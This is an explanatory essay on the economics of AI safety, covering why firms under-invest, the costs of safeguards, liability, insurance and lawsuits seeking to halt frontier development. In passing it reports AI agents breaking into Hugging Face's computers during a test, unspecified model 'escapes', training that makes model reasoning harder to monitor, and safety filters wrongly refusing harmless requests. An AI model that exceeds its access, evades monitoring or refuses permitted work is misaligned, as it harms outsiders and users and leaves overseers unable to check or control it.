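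Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. This is roughly what we would expect if openness is a public good. A low disclosure score doesn't prove that a company is careless or that it shares nothing privately with other developers.

### When a safety method improves the product

Training on human feedback began partly as safety work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach an AI goals that nobody could easily write down as a formula, such as what counts as a good backflip. The method has three steps:

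1. People compare two of the model's outputs and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score outputs so that the scores predict these choices.
3. The original model practises producing outputs that score well.

If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for step 2 is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time when it is one point ahead and 88 percent of the time when it is two points ahead.

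In 2022 OpenAI used this method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method. This kind of training had started as a way to give AI the right goals, and it had become a large part of what made AI worth paying for.

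The published method is a public good that competitors could copy, but they had to collect their own comparisons. These stay private and are valuable partly because they show what customers like. A developer with a promising new alignment method may wait before publishing it because competitors could copy it, but not all developers wait. One commenter on Finke's analysis thought that developers rarely share research that improves their leading models, but many still publish "commercially useful safety work".

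Because such methods pay for themselves, developers will fund them without an agreement, as in the joint-product version of the five-firm example. They have less reason to fund safety work that makes a product slower or more expensive. Monitoring may be an example, if a developer could improve a model's performance by training it in ways that make its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI disagrees with the researchers it dismissed on many points, but in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it accepts their view that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry.

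### Staff and customers who want safety

A developer might do more safety work than its competitors because the work attracts researchers. Several researchers have given up good jobs over ethical or safety concerns. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction.

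These are only a few people, and two of them left the developer with the strongest reputation for safety. Their departures show that some staff care a great deal about safety, but not that a careful company can count on keeping them. The flow of engineers from OpenAI to Anthropic doesn't show what attracted them, since Anthropic was also growing fast and its shares were becoming more valuable. According to 新智元, Dario Amodei warned employees that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission.

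If safety attracts researchers, much of one developer's gain is another's loss. The industry becomes safer if the competition brings new people into the field, or if other developers improve their own safety work to keep their staff. Both effects seem plausible but are hard to measure.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that business customers want models they can easily control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities. A bank would presumably pay more for a model that doesn't invent figures or leak documents. Anthropic's prospectus is more cautious. It states that the returns on safety work are unclear and that this work competes with computing power and talent for limited funds. Companies have legal reasons to sound cautious in a prospectus, while a chief executive giving an interview has commercial reasons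 to sound confident.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers slow for the company and attributes largely to competitors having better models at the time. This suggests that customers care a lot about what a model can do, but it doesn't show how much they would pay for safety when two models are equally capable.

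## Who pays for safety: developers, users and outsiders

People who overfish a bay lose part of their own catch, so they have a reason to follow fishing limits even when nobody is watching. AI developers have less reason to follow safety rules, because other people bear much of the burden of safety measures and much of the harm when those measures are missing. Customers face higher prices, refused requests and later releases because of safety measures. When something goes wrong, a contract may make a business customer responsible, and the victims of a large accident may never get full compensation.

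A developer has less reason to resist a safeguard if it can pass the cost on to its customers. But it also has less reason to prevent accidents if it can avoid compensating the victims.

### Why firms prefer a common standard

Suppose four firms sell the same product, and the price is 20 − Q when they sell Q units in total. Each unit costs 10 to supply. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit, given what the others sell, and that output turns out to equal the price minus the firm's unit cost. Adding up the four outputs gives

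price = (20 + sum of the four unit costs) / 5

So the price is 12, and each firm sells 2 units and earns 4. Now suppose a safeguard adds 1 to the cost of each unit.

| Who uses the safeguard | Price | Profit of a firm that uses it | Profit of a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.0 | – | 4.00 |
| One firm | 12.2 | 1.44 | 4.84 |
| All four | 12.8 | 3.24 | – |

A common standard raises the price by 0.8, while the same cost at only one firm raises it by 0.2. A firm that acts alone loses nearly two thirds of its profit, partly to its competitors, whereas each firm loses about a fifth under the common standard. The four firms together then lose 3.04, and users lose 6.08 through higher prices and forgone purchases, which is two thirds of the total loss.

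The firms would still rather have no standard, unless it made customers willing to pay more. But a firm that already uses the safeguard would more than double its profit, from 1.44 to 3.24, if the law made the other three use it. Careful developers therefore have a commercial reason to ask for rules.

Developers' statements fit this. When Florida asked a court in September 2026 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a spokesman said the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. thezvi interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

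AI models aren't identical products, which weakens the effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a more general version of this model for businesses that build products on AI. A number between 0 and 1 measures how similar the products are. At 0.5, the formulas imply that a cost of 1 raises a firm's price by 0.71 if each of the four firms bears it, and by 0.43 if that firm bears it alone. A firm that acts alone loses less than it would if the products were identical, because some customers prefer its product anyway.

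All this applies only to costs that grow with use, such as the cost of running a safety filter. The safety research team that invents the filter costs the same however many questions customers ask, so in this model its cost doesn't affect the price and comes entirely out of profit.

### Refusals and delays

Safety measures also burden users when a model refuses a harmless request. Anthropic has measured this for a filter meant to stop people from getting dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons, from its models. The first version, which the company described in early 2025, increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

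*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a newer version, which Anthropic ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It refused 0.05 percent of queries, including some it was right to stop, so the rate of wrongful refusals was lower. It added only 3.5 percent as much computing cost as its predecessor did. If that predecessor was the 2025 version, the filter now adds a little under 1 percent to the cost of running the model.

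These figures come from one developer, cover one kind of safeguard and leave out the researchers' salaries. Users probably don't share the burden equally, since a chemist's ordinary questions look more like dangerous ones than most people's do. Still, the costs are low enough that several developers could plausibly bear them without an agreement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

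Even a cheap safeguard can matter to a firm with thin margins. In the four-firm example, a 1 percent rise in unit cost would reduce a firm's profit by 8 percent if only that firm bore the increase and by 2 percent if all four did.

Delay can cost far more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost the company $560 million in revenue. Its customers would also lose a month's use of a better model, but they could switch to a competitor, which they can't do if every developer waits. A joint delay therefore moves some of the cost from developers to users. (This is the loss that subscribers allege in their antitrust suit.)

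### Business customers who carry the risk

Many people use AI through products from companies other than the model's developer. In an example from Tsoy, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency didn't train the underlying model, but it has to deal with the angry customer, and its reputation suffers.

Tsoy models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, and assumes that the businesses bear all the costs of accidents. The provider still has some reason to make its model safer, because the businesses will pay higher fees for a safer one. But it has to bargain over those fees, so it gets only part of what its safety work is worth.

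The shortfall can be large. Suppose the businesses pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training of their own. The provider's investment, as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, is then

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ is how well its safety training carries over to the businesses' own tasks, both between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the provider invests a quarter of the best amount.

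The product needn't be less safe as a result, because in this case the businesses do the safety work that the provider didn't. Twenty travel agencies may each pay to train away a fault that the provider could have fixed once for all of them. Tsoy describes this as a collective action problem among the *customers*, who would gladly pay the provider together to do more but negotiate with it separately.

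Making the provider liable for accidents has a limited effect, because the provider may recover the cost through higher fees. A legal minimum for the provider's own safety work does raise its investment, though a very strict minimum could drive it out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and concentrates on frequent, smaller errors, which businesses can learn to expect and bargain over.

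Contracts sometimes shift costs from customers to developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that AI vendors have promised to defend business customers against certain claims. Microsoft and OpenAI did so for copyright claims in 2023, presumably because customers were reluctant to buy without that protection. Large customers can demand such terms, but someone who signs up for a chatbot mostly has to accept what the developer offers.

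A contract also can't bind people who never signed it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

### Harm that a firm can't pay for

Outsiders have no contract or price to negotiate with the developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face wasn't buying the product under test, so it couldn't have protected itself by choosing a safer one. Such victims depend on the courts for compensation, which is limited to what the company can pay.

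In 1986 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the "judgment-proof problem", which arises when a firm's assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm has assets of 50 and a 2 percent chance of causing harm of 500. The expected harm is 2 percent of 500, or 10. The firm can lose only its 50, so it expects to pay 1.

If the firm could remove the risk for 5, society would gain 10 but the firm would save only 1, so it won't take the precaution. It also won't choose to buy full insurance, since a fair premium would be 10 and it has only 1 to protect.

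A bankrupt firm also loses its future profits, which Shavell's simple case leaves out. If those profits are worth 250, the firm has 300 at stake and an expected loss of 6, so spending 5 on safety is worthwhile. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses research on this survival motive and finds that it can make firms either more or less careful. A firm whose main worry is being sued into bankruptcy may be very careful. A start-up that expects to go under unless it grows fast has little future to protect, and will spend less on safety to keep up with its competitors.

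In 2024 Cristian Trout thought frontier developers were to some extent judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* therefore recommended making them carry insurance, because liability alone wouldn't make them careful enough. By December 2025 Trout had partly changed his mind. He asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller start-ups plausibly couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from nervous investors.

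That estimate is already out of date. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could now pay $20 billion outright. But if an accident did $1 trillion of damage, that money would cover only 13 percent of it. The company has also promised about $450 billion to suppliers of computing power over the next seven to ten years.

Anthropic's owners have much more to lose than its cash, since media reports have put the company's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. This supports Trout's revised view that other problems, such as the race for market share, now matter more than firms' inability to pay damages. A high company value doesn't help with the very worst accidents, since nobody could sue over human extinction.

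### Insurance and shared liability

Insurance can make a firm pay for a risk in advance. In Shavell's example, a law requiring full cover would make the firm pay a premium of 10 each year. If the insurer could see whether the firm had taken the precaution, it would charge almost nothing once the firm had done so, and the firm would therefore spend the 5. If the insurer couldn't tell, the premium would stay at 10 and the firm would have even less reason to be careful than before, since the insurer would now pay for the accident.

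Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to insure only against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Ordinary product faults would be left to the market, where customers complain and insurers already sell cover. He would prefer one specialised insurer or a mutual like the nuclear utilities', and would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurance subsidiary.

Besides paying claims, a mutual would have reason to fund safety research that benefits all its members, because an insurer's costs depend on its customers' accidents and not on which of them wins the race. For much the same reason, American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles. Requiring AI developers to join a mutual would in effect require them to join a shared safety programme, so no one would have to persuade the last firm to take part.

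Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it didn't fund the paper. Insurers may not be able to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones will charge them all the same premium, which rewards the careless ones. Trout does think the case for insurance is stronger because founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

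Developers have little insurance for such events. Existing policies usually exclude losses from war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. The $300 million is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion in Trout's test. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

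When a developer can't pay for all the harm it is responsible for, one option is to make other developers pay the rest. Benjamin Gil Friedman called this "shared residual liability" in the title of a 2025 paper. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) includes such a rule in a larger scheme, along with a mutual insurer and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens. It predicts that shared liability will encourage developers to police one another, since they already share a reputation.

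In Shavell's example, the careless firm pays 50 and leaves 450 unpaid. If four larger competitors split the 450 equally, each expects to pay 2 percent of 112.5, or 2.25. Their combined expected loss from the firm's carelessness would be 9, so they would gain by paying 5 for its precautions.

But the careless firm still has only 50 to lose. It could refuse to act unless the others paid it 8, and they would be better off agreeing. Shared liability therefore gives developers a strong reason to control a careless competitor, but no way to do it. They would need a mutual insurer that could raise the competitor's premium, or a regulator that could stop it from operating without insurance. Developers would also have a new reason to keep small firms out of the market, since the others would bear most of the risk from a firm with few assets.

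### What the law covers now

The United States has no liability system for frontier AI like the one it has for nuclear power. People injured by AI mostly rely on ordinary state law, which usually requires them to show that a developer was negligent or sold a defective product. Large harms would be especially hard to trace if several companies' systems had contributed to them.

Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that a developer sued in California can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

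The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further and treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. If the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove a defect, a court may presume one. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so consumers keep their rights regardless of the terms of service.

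The directive has gaps where outsiders are most exposed. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or property used only for work. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws. In most EU countries, a developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which might often be true of AI. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

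### The suit to halt development

Compensation is of little use if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Four non-profit groups sued five leading developers on 12 November 2026 because they want a court in San Francisco to prevent such harm. The groups are the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*).

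The groups want an immediate order that bars each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which also covers business practices that break other laws or harm the public. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, citing the escapes of 2026 and the executives' own warnings.

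Such an order would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because a company with no assets can obey it as easily as a rich one. It would also bind all five companies at once, so none would fall behind the others by complying. But developers elsewhere could continue, and users would bear much of the burden by going without better models.

The legal route is difficult. Private plaintiffs can use the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves. This is presumably why the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A judge may also doubt that a consumer statute allows a court to stop an industry, particularly when most of the harm has yet to happen.

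Much of the suit's evidence is what developers have said about their own risks, including Anthropic's statement that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Even if the suit fails, lawyers may therefore advise developers to say less, which would make it harder for outsiders and competitors to learn what has gone wrong.

State governments are trying something similar. Florida's request for outside oversight of OpenAI was still pending in November. Eight other states sued the company in October over harm to users, and want a court to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. These cases target one developer, so if the states won, OpenAI alone would bear the cost of the safeguards.

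### Do the costs come back to developers?

Developers could reply that they already pay for accidents through lost customers and a damaged reputation. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could lose customers and revenue if it failed to prevent harmful uses, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. It also warned that a serious incident at any developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Prospectuses tend to err on the side of caution, but experience in nuclear power and chemicals suggests that the danger of an industry-wide backlash is real.

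The reply is strongest for frequent faults that customers can see. Trout thinks developers already have good reason to work on these, and that incentives fail for rare harm to outsiders. He cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. More respondents answered "much more" when the question left out everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests that they considered catastrophic risks the most neglected.

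Lost customers may also be too small a penalty. Suppose an accident would cost the firm in Shavell's example 150 in lost business on top of its 50 in assets. The firm would then expect to lose 4, still less than the 5 the precaution costs and much less than the 10 society expects to lose. If some customers moved to competitors, the industry would lose even less than the firm.

The third quarter of 2026 was an early test of whether customers punish accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but according to thezvi, it was Anthropic that struggled that quarter, whose models were weaker at the time. Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own, so customers who cared about safety had no clearly better choice between the two. Still, OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much business over the attack.
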